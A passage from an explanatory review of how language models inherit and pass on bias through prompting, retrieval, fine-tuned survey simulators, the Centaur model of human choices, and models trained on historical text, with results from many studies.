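A researcher who changes only a model's input avoids the risks of new training data, but the model's existing biases remain in its weights. A prompt or a set of retrieved documents can weaken or strengthen the effect of those biases on the output, or add other biases.

### The same test before and after prompting

Sivakumar and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested four chat models on 3,160 sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun. In half of the sentences the grammar shows which occupation the pronoun refers to, and in the other half it could be either. The researchers first had each model continue the text without instructions, then gave it the sentences as multiple-choice questions, either alone or after three worked examples. For each of 40 occupations, they measured the size of the gap between how often the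 model picked it for "he" and for "she". The bias is again the average of these gaps.

For Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 21.96% to 9.88% with the multiple-choice question alone and to 11.18% with worked examples. The occupations that leaned furthest towards men or women were mostly the same after prompting, and the biases before and after had a correlation of 0.94. Part of the fall may come from the answer format, which seems to have included "Unknown" as an option. Most of the change was in the ambiguous sentences, where "Unknown" is the right answer. For Falcon 40B, the average bias fell only from 29.46% to 28.23%.

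The correlations for gender were at least 0.94 across all four models. The paper prints identical multiple-choice results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake, but Llama 3 70B and Falcon show the same pattern. Sivakumar and colleagues present the high correlations as a challenge to the earlier classifier studies, which mostly found weak links between a starting model's bias and its later behaviour. Both results can be right, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and prompting doesn't.

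On a separate question-answering test, correlations were weaker for bias by nationality (0.42), sexual orientation (0.47) and religion (0.69). The correlation for age was 0.98, but it compares only two groups, old and not old, so it shows little more than that the model favoured the same group both times. All of these results come from one small model.

The study shows a correlation but does not establish its cause. The prompted model has the same weights as the unprompted one, so its stereotypes must come from those weights or from the prompt. But the part of the model that links "nurse" with "she" when it continues a text may not be the part that matters when it answers a question. Sivakumar and colleagues reduced Mistral's bias from 34.06% to 26.95% by neutralising ten internal components, but they report the effect only for text continuation. Repeating the multiple-choice test on the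 altered model would show whether the change also reduces bias in its answers.

### Prompts meant to remove bias

Sivakumar and colleagues also tried several prompts designed to reduce bias. One is an instruction to avoid stereotypes. Another has the model answer first with neutral placeholders, then with the original words. A third puts reversed stereotypes, such as that all or most flutists are men, before the question. The table gives the average bias, followed by the correlation with the unprompted model.

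| Prompt | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.88%, 0.94 | 28.23%, 0.97 |
| Instruction to avoid stereotypes | 11.81%, 0.94 | 29.72%, 0.98 |
| Neutral placeholders first | 5.98%, 0.88 | 17.98%, 0.93 |
| Reversed stereotypes, "most" | 18.12%, −0.74 | 12.27%, 0.58 |
| Reversed stereotypes, "all" | 28.96%, −0.80 | 15.48%, 0.87 |

The plain instruction slightly increased the bias in both models. Reversed stereotypes roughly halved Falcon's bias, but they reversed the direction of Llama's and made it up to three times as large. Placeholders reduced the bias in both, though Falcon's accuracy on the unambiguous sentences fell from 92.8% to 77.1%. A prompt that reduces bias in one model can therefore increase it in another.

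Worked examples had a more predictable effect. With 100 examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 30.64% if the examples followed stereotypes and 20.55% if they contradicted them. Even with the contradicting examples, its biases had a correlation of 0.92 with those of the unprompted model.

Instructions can fail in ordinary research tasks too. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models as graders, with a prompt instructing them not to penalise grammar, spelling or informal language. Both still showed a bias related to writing style, with medium to very large effects. The paper concludes that the bias lies too deep in the weights for a prompt to override. That may be true, but one prompt's failure doesn't show that every prompt would fail.

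Some biases depend on the wording of the question, and these seem to be easier to remove. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked four models 4,442 opinion questions and then changed the scenario around each question. Only about a quarter of the strong preferences remained, and these were harder to remove with either prompts or further fine-tuning. Before trying to correct a bias, a researcher can therefore reword the test to get some idea of how hard the bias will be to remove.

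### From the query to the answer

Retrieval adds documents to the prompt, which creates several more ways for bias to enter. For example, a historian might connect a chat model to a collection of old newspapers and ask who started a riot during a strike.

| Link | What happens | How bias can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The historian types a question | The wording suggests a political side or a dialect |
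| Embedding model | A model turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings | Some passages come out as similar for reasons unrelated to the question, such as style |
| Ranking | A program sorts the passages by similarity and keeps the first few | One side takes most of the top places |
| Documents | The program adds those passages to the model's input | The collection itself favours one side |
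| Answering model | The chat model writes an answer | It follows a slanted passage, or fills a gap from its own associations |

The embedding model is also a pretrained language model, so a retrieval system usually has two starting models, each with inherited biases. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) cites evidence that a passage's length, the position of the search terms and the formality of its style affect how highly embedding models rank it. They can also rank AI-written text above human-written text. If the historian had added machine-written summaries to the collection, the search might return them ahead of the original articles.

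An embedding model's knowledge can affect the search as well. According to *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026), embedding models tend to favour passages containing the answer they already associate with a question. That helps when there is one well-known answer. But if a local archive credits a forgotten engineer with an invention, the search may put passages about the famous inventor usually credited with it first. The answering model would then appear to confirm the usual story using the archive's documents.

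### Stereotyped documents and ambiguous questions

In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) built document collections with a known slant to measure the documents' influence. The documents were 64,142 single sentences from nine datasets that pair each stereotype, such as one about women's driving, with its opposite. For each question, the search program gave a model ten sentences drawn from the stereotypes, their opposites or both.

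Some of the questions were ambiguous. One says that a man and a woman were late for a meeting and asks which of them was the secretary, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score for such questions, as a percentage, is

100 × (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all ambiguous questions

Averaged over six models, the slant of the documents was the main driver of biased answers about gender, age, race and religion. The effect was much weaker when the question itself contained enough information to settle the answer. These are the scores of four models on ambiguous questions about gender:

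| Model | No documents | Stereotypes | Both | Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 5.65 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, chat | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |

The fuller gender results cover 16 models. All of them had higher bias scores with the stereotyped sentences than with no documents, and for ten the two confidence intervals did not overlap. Even Qwen2.5 72B, which showed almost no bias without documents, scored higher with the stereotyped sentences, so a low initial score did not prevent the increase.

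Bias scores still varied widely between answering models, from 2.28 to 39.83 with the same stereotyped collection. Three of the 16 models, including o4-mini, scored slightly higher with the opposite sentences than with no documents, although Zhang and colleagues write that these sentences reduced bias in every model. Perhaps any sentences about men and women make a model more likely to choose one or the other instead of answering "unknown".

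Debiasing prompts became less reliable when the documents were slanted. Without documents, a placeholder method like the one in the Apple study cut the bias score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model from 10.02 to 0.69. With stereotyped documents, it cut the score only from 24.01 to 23.0. It eliminated the bias in GPT-3.5 and increased it in two other models. Having GPT-3.5 first write a neutral summary of the documents worked more consistently, reducing the size of the bias in all four models tested.

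Few research collections consist of single-sentence stereotypes, so these are an extreme test. In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) gave Llama 3 8B passages of about 250 words from Wikipedia or the web, and retrieval lowered its bias. On their main set of tests, the average bias score was 2.72 without documents, 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with web text. The score fell for nine of ten kinds of bias and rose for socio-economic status.

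Parihar and Cheng attribute the improvement to the variety of the retrieved text. But the two collections had nearly the same effect although they differed in quality, so it is also possible that any long passage reduces the influence of the stereotype in the question. Adding irrelevant passages would test this. The improvement disappeared when the model reasoned step by step before answering. With reasoning, the score was 2.77 without documents and about 3.4 to 3.5 with them. All these figures come from single runs.

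### A neutral collection and a slanted one

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, found a simple relationship between the bias of the retrieved passages and that of the answers. They scored both from −1 (all on one side) to 1 (all on the other). To a good approximation,

bias of answers = s × bias of retrieved passages + b

where s measures how strongly the answering model follows the passages, and b is the bias that remains when the passages are balanced.

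In the invented example of the historian's collection, −1 means that everything favours the strikers and 1 means that everything favours the employers, with s = 0.5 and b = −0.2. A retriever is "neutral" here if it returns passages in the same proportions as the collection.

| Collection, strikers : employers | Retriever | Passages returned | Their bias | Bias of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | Neutral | 50 : 50 | 0 | −0.2 |
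| 50 : 50 | Slanted | 70 : 30 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 80 : 20 | Neutral | 80 : 20 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

Counting the articles in the collection would reveal a slanted collection (last row) but not a slanted retriever (second row). Adding articles from employers' newspapers would help with the slanted collection. For the slanted retriever, the historian would do better to replace the embedding model or correct its ranking. Even the first row isn't neutral, because the answering model has its own bias.

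"Neutral" is also ambiguous for a retriever. A retriever that returned equal numbers of documents from each side of the 80:20 collection would be neutral between the two sides but would overrepresent the employers relative to the archive. The right standard depends on whether the historian wants a balanced account of the strike or a faithful picture of what the newspapers printed.

*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) tested six retrievers on about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning and right-leaning sources for each story. A model wrote 3,723 pairs of search queries. Both queries in a pair asked about the same aspect of the same story, but one was phrased from a left-leaning perspective and the other from a right-leaning one. All six retrievers returned more articles from the side that the query suggested.

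The effect was small. For the first ten results, the researchers calculated

(right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / 10

and the average difference between the right-leaning and left-leaning query was 0.023 to 0.045. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the score by 0.2, so the difference amounts to one such replacement in every four to nine pairs of queries. It persisted after an adjustment for the words in the queries. But a researcher who asks many questions from the same point of view could still get a slightly slanted sample of a balanced archive.

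The dialect of a question affected how well retrievers found the right document. Tang and colleagues searched 112,165 doctors' replies for the one that answered a patient's question. Each search scored 1 if that reply came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. When software rewrote 4,999 questions to include features of African American English, the average score fell by 0.023 to 0.051, depending on the retriever. The rewriting was clumsy in places, which probably exaggerates the effect. Questions that patients had written themselves showed a larger gap for most retrievers, but those questions also differed in subject. Neither experiment measured how much the final answers changed.

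### Two collections and the same answering model

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scored each link on the same scale, where −1 means all liberal or all male. They used two collections, a balanced one of paired liberal and conservative statements and a slanted one of biographies, mostly of men. For every question, the model had to choose between two acceptable answers, such as Plato or Susanne Langer as an influential philosopher.

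| | Political views | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0 | −0.49 |
| First passage retrieved | −0.12 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | −0.72 | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one passage | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five passages | −0.25 | −0.66 |

Retrieval more than halved Llama's political lean. It also turned a model that chose men and women almost equally into one that chose men 90% of the time. In both cases the retriever was more slanted than its collection, so a researcher who checked only the mix of biographies would have underestimated the slant.

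### Correcting the retriever

If the answering model has a lean of its own, a balanced retriever won't produce balanced answers. Setting the bias of the answers to zero in Kim and colleagues' formula gives

bias of retrieved passages = −b / s

In the historian's example that is 0.4, which means 70% of the passages come from the employers' side. Kim and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning an embedding model of 109 million parameters into 120 versions with different biases. They connected some of these versions to six answering models, whose weights they left unchanged.

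To balance the answers, the embedding model usually had to be biased in the opposite direction from the answering model. To name men and women equally often, Llama 3.1 405B needed passages with a score of +0.32, or about two passages on women for every one on a man. An embedding model could thus offset the bias of an answering model thousands of times its size. For political questions, Mistral needed +0.53 and Llama 3.1 8B needed +0.40. Llama 405B had scored −0.81 without documents but needed only +0.04, so balanced passages would have been nearly enough for it.

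The correction has to fit the whole system. For example, a retriever adjusted for Mistral would push Llama 405B towards conservative answers. Small changes in the balance of the document collection did little harm. As the collection's bias grew, the bias of the answers grew at a steady rate, except with a heavily fine-tuned embedding model.

Zhao and colleagues left the embedding model alone and changed the ranking instead. They extended the formula to several passages by giving each position its own weight:

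bias of answers = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + b

where E₁ is the average bias of the passages in first place, E₂ of those in second place, and so on. The weights differ between models. Llama, for example, relied most on the first passages. The researchers estimated the weights from experiments with controlled passages, then had a program choose the most relevant ranking whose predicted bias was between −0.1 and 0.1.

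The measured bias fell within those limits in 17 of 24 settings. With two passages per question, Llama's gender bias went from −0.80 to 0.02. The chosen passages scored 0.89 for relevance, on a scale where 1 is the best possible pair from the 20 candidates and 0 is the worst. Llama's political bias went from −0.26 to −0.04 with almost no loss of relevance, because the political collection had plenty of passages from both sides. The method did not help with Gemma's political answers.

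To use this method, a researcher must label every passage as belonging to one of two groups and have test questions for which an even split is the right target. Zhao and colleagues stress that their target follows from the design of their questions. An even split would make little sense for a question that the evidence settles.

### Does grounding a model in documents make it neutral?

The evidence supports a limited version of the claim. Balanced passages can greatly reduce a model's political lean, and ordinary reference text somewhat reduced stereotypes in Parihar and Cheng's tests. But slanted passages can add a bias that the model barely had, as the biographies did. Grounding makes the answers depend more on the document collection and the retriever, so it can move them toward or away from neutral.

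The improvement may also be smaller in open-ended work. Zhao and colleagues gave the model two answers and told it to choose "based on the CONTEXT". When a historian asks for a two-page account of the strike, the model can emphasise some passages over others and may add background that none of them contain.

Documents also affected how often models refused to answer. Gemma refused 89% of Zhao and colleagues' political questions without documents and 15.5% with one passage, while Mistral's refusals fell from 65.5% to zero. The answers Mistral gave became more balanced, with their bias score moving from about −0.65 to −0.32. Its overall score moved further from zero, from −0.225 to −0.32, because refusals count as zero and had made the model look more balanced without documents.

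A useful check is to ask the same questions with no documents, with the passages the system normally retrieves, and with a hand-picked set that is balanced by the study's own standard. Comparing the first two sets of answers shows what retrieval changes. If the answers are still slanted with the hand-picked set, the cause is probably the answering model or the prompt, and better search alone won't fix it.

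## Models fine-tuned to predict survey answers and experimental choices

Prompting and retrieval don't change a model's weights, so the model keeps its own lean. Social scientists who want a model to answer like a particular population often fine-tune it on real people's answers. The resulting *survey simulator* stands in for respondents who would be slow or expensive to reach. It is biased if its answers differ from those the population would have given, which researchers can measure with an ordinary survey. This bias carries over into the findings, so a simulator that answers to the left of real voters will lead a study to overstate how left-wing they are.

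### From questionnaire to training example

Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Convenience Samples*, turned a German survey on the 2017 election into training data, with one example per respondent. The input described the person through details such as age, education, place of residence, religiosity and views on immigration, and the target was the party they said they had voted for. Training counted only errors on the answer, measured as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the party the person reported.

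If 60% of people with a certain profile vote for one party and 40% for another, this error is lowest on average when the model gives the two parties probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, not when it always predicts the more popular party. So in principle the model can learn the spread of answers as well as the average.

The spread of answers matters because moderate answers and opposite extremes can give the same average, as with political test scores. Many studies also depend on relations between variables, such as whether education is correlated with trust in science. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested all of these, along with how well a simulator tracks each individual.

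Choi and colleagues used data from 1,466 South Koreans who had rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the ratings of 74 of these people and had it predict those of the other 1,392. One version wrote its ratings as text, and another had a new output layer that chose among the possible ratings. The main outcome was how much more accurate a person found the true claims than the false ones. The researchers related this difference to 12 characteristics, such as age, education and scepticism.

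| | Real respondents | Text version | Output-layer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of false claims (1 to 4) | 2.04 | 1.57 | 2.01 |
| Average rating of true claims (1 to 4) | 3.13 | 3.21 | 3.23 |
| Characteristics related to the outcome in the right direction | – | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Average strength of those relations, compared with reality | 1 | 0.50 | 1.28 |
| Correlation with individuals' real outcomes | – | 0.17 | 0.37 |

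The text version did no better than chance at predicting the direction of a relation, although both versions used the same starting model and the same 74 people. The output-layer version predicted the averages nearly correctly but exaggerated the relations by about a quarter. Either version would have produced errors in a study of who believes misinformation, though the output-layer version's errors would have been much smaller. The comparison used only this one sample, so the ranking might differ with another.

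### Average bias in three surveys

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used four fairly small models to simulate answers to three American survey questions. One asked what people had eaten in the past 24 hours, from which the researchers calculated average energy intake. The others asked whether people lived better than their parents had, and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. The researchers measured bias as the difference between the simulated and real averages, as a percentage of the real average.

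| Simulator | Diet | Living standards | Supreme Court | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, only a description of each person | 88.1% | 47.5% | 31.2% | 55.6% |
| Fine-tuned on earlier answers from the same survey | 7.0% | 34.3% | 62.7% | 34.7% |
| Fine-tuned on a general opinion dataset | 180.8% | 44.8% | 33.1% | 86.2% |

The very poor result for general opinion data in the last column comes almost entirely from the diet question. Training on multiple-choice opinions prepares a model poorly for listing a day's meals. On the two opinion questions, the third simulator had an average bias of 39%, about the same as without fine-tuning and lower than the 48% for the simulator trained on the survey itself.

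Fine-tuning on the survey's own answers worked for diet, where people had already answered the same question on another day, but it hardly beat simply reusing the previous day's answers, which gave a bias of 7.6%. For the opinion surveys, the earlier answers were to other questions, and training on them doubled the bias on the Supreme Court question. Training on answers from the same survey is evidently not enough if they don't cover the question being predicted.

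### Correcting the average with human answers

Krsteski and colleagues then corrected the simulated averages using 100 human answers to the question of interest, a procedure called *rectification*. An invented example with a five-point scale shows how it works:

1. The model predicts the answers of 10,000 people from their descriptions. The average is 4.0.
2. The researcher puts the question to 100 other people from the same population. Their average is 3.0.
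3. The model predicts the answers of those 100 people too. The average is 3.9, so the model is 0.9 too high for them.
4. The researcher subtracts this error from the first average and gets 4.0 − 0.9 = 3.1.

The general formula is

corrected average = human average + λ × (model's average for the 10,000 − model's average for the 100)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model counts. The steps above use λ = 1. With λ = 0, the result is just the human average. If the model is too high by the same amount for everybody, the error cancels out. All the model contributes is its estimate of how the 100 people differ from the rest, here by 0.1.

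With λ = 1, the average bias fell from 34.7% to 7.3% for the simulator trained on the survey itself, and from 86.2% to 19.1% for the one trained on general opinion data. In theory the correction leaves no systematic error, so the remaining bias was probably mostly due to which 100 people the researchers happened to draw, made worse by erratic predictions.

The erratic predictions have a price, which one can express as an *effective sample size*: the number of plain human answers that would give an equally precise average. Suppose people's answers have a variance of 1, the model's predictions have a variance of 0.8, and the covariance between them is only 0.1. With λ = 1, the precision depends on the variance of the difference between answer and prediction:

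1 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.6

The 100 human answers now give only as much precision as about 63 (100 / 1.6) would on their own, ignoring the small uncertainty in the average over 10,000 people. Krsteski and colleagues found losses of this size, 37% for the simulator trained on the survey and 43% for the other. Averaging the 100 human answers and ignoring the model would have given a more precise result.

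A better λ avoids the loss. In the example, the best value is the covariance divided by the variance of the predictions, 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. This lowers the variance to 0.9875, so the 100 answers give about as precise an estimate as 101 would. When Krsteski and colleagues chose λ this way, bias fell to 2.8% and 3.5%, and the effective sample size rose by 1.7% and 1.3%. The chosen values of λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3 depending on the question, so the corrected results came almost entirely from the 100 people. The largest gain was 14%, on diet, from a model that was given a summary of each person's past behaviour but was not fine-tuned.

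For these three questions, rectification protected well against a biased simulator, but the simulator added little information beyond the human answers. It could add more where its predictions follow individual differences more closely.

The human answers used for correction must be different from those used for fine-tuning, because a model that has memorised its training answers makes no error on them, which leaves nothing to subtract. Choi and colleagues had this problem with their text version. Correction moved its average for false claims only from 1.57 to 1.58, when the real average was 2.04. When 1,000 human answers were divided between the two uses in the diet survey, bias was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

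Rectification also corrects only the average, so the simulated answers stay as biased as before. A correction that suits the whole population may not suit every group. When Krsteski and colleagues applied the same correction to all the diet predictions, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%.

### Training on students, Thuringians or the unemployed

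The German election survey shows more directly what happens to a starting model's bias. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B predicted far too many votes for Die Linke, the most left-wing of the larger parties. GPT-4o predicted too many votes for parties at both extremes and hardly any non-voters. After Holtdirk and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 80% of the respondents, its predicted vote shares were close to the real ones. Fine-tuning on a large representative sample had removed most of the inherited bias, at least for this question. But standard statistical classifiers did equally well with the same data and need much less computing.

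Fine-tuning had a clearer advantage when the sample was small and unrepresentative. Holtdirk and colleagues trained models only on students, who made up 6% of the respondents, and used them to predict the votes of the general population. The fine-tuned 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models came closer to the real vote shares than either the statistical classifiers or the models without fine-tuning. Llama's original training data presumably contained information about how older Germans vote that a sample of students could not provide. Knowledge inherited from a base model can therefore offset a bias in the data used to fine-tune it.

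This worked only partly. When the researchers removed the question about party identification, the best predictor of people's vote, the model trained on students predicted too many left-leaning voters and non-voters, as one would expect from a student sample. Models trained only on people from Thuringia, in eastern Germany, predicted too many Christian Democrats and too few Greens, which also reflected their sample. Models trained only on the unemployed, who made up 2% of respondents, predicted too many non-voters and were no better than models without fine-tuning.

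All of this concerns one election, whose result was public long before anyone trained these models. Holtdirk and colleagues doubt that the models had simply memorized the result, because the models' predictions were so inaccurate without fine-tuning.

### Base and chat models as simulators

Holtdirk and colleagues fine-tuned chat models, but *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to consider base models instead. The researchers compared three base models with their chat versions on 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 American survey, without fine-tuning them on survey data. In one task, the models answered many times in the role of a respondent, such as a Republican, and the researchers counted the answers. In the other, the models directly estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option.

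The table gives the distance between simulated and real percentages, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences. A distance of 0.25 means that a quarter of the simulated answers would have to move to another option to match the real percentages.

| | Qwen3 14B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering as individuals, base model | 0.263 | 0.248 | 0.274 |
| Answering as individuals, chat model | 0.458 | 0.372 | 0.427 |
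| Estimating percentages, base model | 0.236 | 0.278 | 0.223 |
| Estimating percentages, chat model | 0.213 | 0.285 | 0.185 |

Base models were much better at answering as individuals, while chat models were usually better at estimating percentages. The chat models' main problem as respondents was that they kept giving nearly the same answer, even at a setting that makes the output more random.

The base models achieved about the same distance as assuming that people split equally among the four options, which gives 0.271. But they clearly beat the equal split on a measure that penalises a wrong answer less if it is next to the right one on the scale.

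Base models also typically shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while chat models roughly doubled them. Someone studying polarisation with a chat model could easily report a divide that comes mostly from the model's stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. Most chat models also lean left, but correcting the overall average for that wouldn't shrink the exaggerated gap.

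### Fine-tuning on one group's answers

A researcher could train a separate model on a group's answers instead of describing the group in the prompt. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tried this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* with 719 political questions on which most very liberal Democrats disagreed with most very conservative Republicans. They trained one copy of a model on the liberal group's majority answers to 345 of the questions and another on the conservative group's, then tested both on the remaining 374.

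Training on a few hundred questions was enough to reverse the model's strong liberal lean. Before training, the model gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the test questions. Afterwards, the liberal and conservative copies gave the answer of the group they were trained on 93% of the time on average, so the conservative copy must have done so at least about 86% of the time, even if the liberal copy always did.

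Dierking and colleagues use the term *default collapse* for this result, in which nearly all of the model's answers express the same view when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one. The models also became harder to steer. The share of questions for which the model could give each group's answer on request fell from 46% before training to 31% afterwards. In a larger experiment on cultural values, such as personal autonomy against the interests of the group, this share fell from 88% to under 1% after training on one side. The loss was smaller when the models wrote freely. Their score for following an instruction to take the opposing side fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale.

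Further training on a different task, matching each answer to the group it belongs to, partly undid the damage. The model could then answer for either group on 66% of political questions, a higher share than before any training, but by default it still answered as the group it was trained on in 90% of cases.

The design made collapse more likely than with ordinary survey data. Every training answer was the group's majority answer, so a group in which 70% agreed appeared unanimous in the training data. Training on individual answers, as Holtdirk and colleagues did, keeps the other 30%, but preference tuning may not. In the experiment on cultural values, strong preference tuning produced an about equally strong default whether all the simulated raters agreed (92%) or only 75% did (93%). With a 55% majority, the figure was 70%.

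### Centaur's claims

Centaur is a more ambitious simulator, meant to predict people's behavior in almost any psychology experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 3.1 70B and fine-tuned it on their Psych-101 dataset, which records 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text. In an experiment on learning categories, for instance, the text gives the shape the participant saw, the key they pressed and the correct key on each trial, and the model predicts the next key press. Training counted only errors in predicting the human choices. It used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights at lower precision.

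*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), the version published in *Nature*, reports that Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in nearly every comparison. It also predicted well when tasks were changed or given new cover stories, and in some subject areas missing from its training data. Fine-tuning brought its internal states slightly closer to human brain activity, though in a sentence-reading test the correlation was only 0.007 higher than plain Llama's. The paper presents Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

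### Objections and replies

Many cognitive scientists dispute that last claim. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms and rule out some patterns of behavior. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could learn that pattern if the data contained it. They add that the first version of the Centaur paper called Centaur a unified model of cognition and that the published version softened that claim. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes a similar criticism, though both papers value the dataset.

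The best reply to Orr and colleagues is that a model can help researchers find an explanation without being one. The *Nature* paper gives an example in which people chose between two products using expert ratings. A reasoning model generated a strategy that people might be using. It scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and revised the strategy. The revised version scored 71.7, and a person can understand it. This supports Centaur as a research tool, which is a smaller claim than the one Orr and colleagues criticize.

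According to a news article in Science (2025), other critics pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. It plausibly inherited the digit recall from Llama, which can look back at its whole input, while people have to hold digits in memory. Training on human choices apparently didn't suppress that ability. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur, like human observers, predicts human players of a simple game better than artificial ones, and took this as a sign that it had learned something important about human cognition. But a model trained on millions of human choices should predict people's moves better than moves generated by an equation anyway, so this is weak evidence about how it does so.

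It's also unclear how much of Centaur's performance depends on fine-tuning. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models documents about a well-known decision task instead of training them on it. These models fit human choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. The result covers one of 160 tasks, but Binz and colleagues had based claims about both behaviour and the brain on that task.

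The participants in Psych-101 come mostly from Western, educated, rich and democratic societies, and the data lacks details such as age or social position that would let the model tell them apart. This limitation, acknowledged in the *Nature* paper, may be the most important one for neutrality, because even a perfect copy of these choices would be a biased picture of people in general.

### Does the model read the experiment?

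Some critics suspect that Centaur mostly continues patterns in a participant's earlier choices and ignores the task. In earlier studies, much of its accuracy had survived when researchers removed the instructions or everything except the choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this on smaller models that they had trained on the same data. They removed parts of the text and calculated how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained:

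(error of guessing − error with parts removed) / (error of guessing − error with the full text)

| Text given to the model | Advantage remaining, average of 27 experiments |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Instructions cut to the response options, contents of stimuli and feedback masked ("a shape", "some points") | −0.12 |
| Only the response options and earlier choices | −0.26 |

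To predict choices, the models needed descriptions of what participants saw and what happened after each choice, but not most of the instructions. This is good evidence that they use the contents of the experiment. It doesn't show how well people's earlier choices alone predict their later ones, because the models had never trained on masked text. A score below zero means they did worse than guessing, which suggests that the unfamiliar format made their predictions worse. A model trained on choices alone might do much better.

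### Fourteen starting models on the same data

In their main experiment, which is directly relevant to inheritance, Oh and Gobet fine-tuned 14 base models on Psych-101. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Olmo families and had from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. Oh and Gobet avoided chat models because Binz and other researchers had found that post-training makes models less like people. The table covers the eight Llama and Qwen models, whose results are the most comparable. It shows the typical probability that a model gave to the choice a person actually made, calculated from the average error.

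| | New participants, familiar experiments | 18 new experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 60% | 45% |
| Worst fine-tuned model | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen3 14B without fine-tuning | 52% | 42% |

On familiar experiments, the starting model hardly mattered. With a high enough LoRA rank, a model of 600 million parameters matched the researchers' own reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. On new experiments, the same models performed very differently, and the larger ones kept most of the advantage they had before fine-tuning. Only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat an untuned Qwen3 14B. Fine-tuning on Psych-101 seems to determine how a model responds to situations the dataset covers, while the starting model determines how it responds to others. Preference data may affect reward models in the same way.

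However, Oh and Gobet measured accuracy, and two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Their results therefore don't show whether a Llama version and a Qwen version err in the same direction, for example on risky choices, even in familiar experiments. A psychologist who wants to simulate a new kind of experiment could run it on several of these public models to check whether the predicted effect changes with the starting model. If it does, the prediction can't yet be treated as a finding about people.

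## Language models trained only on historical text

The models that Oh and Gobet fine-tuned depended heavily on their starting model when tested on experiments unlike their training data. Similarly, when a historian fine-tunes a modern chat model on old letters, the model falls back on what it learned from later text for any subject the letters don't cover. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot help knowing about the war that followed. The most thorough solution is to train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen year, called its *cutoff*, so that it inherits no bias from modern weights.

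### Imitating 1914 with a modern model

Training from scratch is expensive, so Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tried cheaper methods first. They had models continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, and trained a small classifier to estimate when a text was published. The table shows how much the estimated dates of the continuations differed from those of real passages. The measure is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

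| Model | Difference from real passages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted with one period passage | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with 20 period passages | 0.350 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on about 2,000 period passages | 0.002 |
| GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 | 0.006 |

The prompt gave GPT-4o the date and asked for the same style, but the classifier most often placed the resulting text in the twenty-first century. Fine-tuning worked as well as training from scratch by this measure, though the classifier was trained only to date texts and probably relied on rough features of style.

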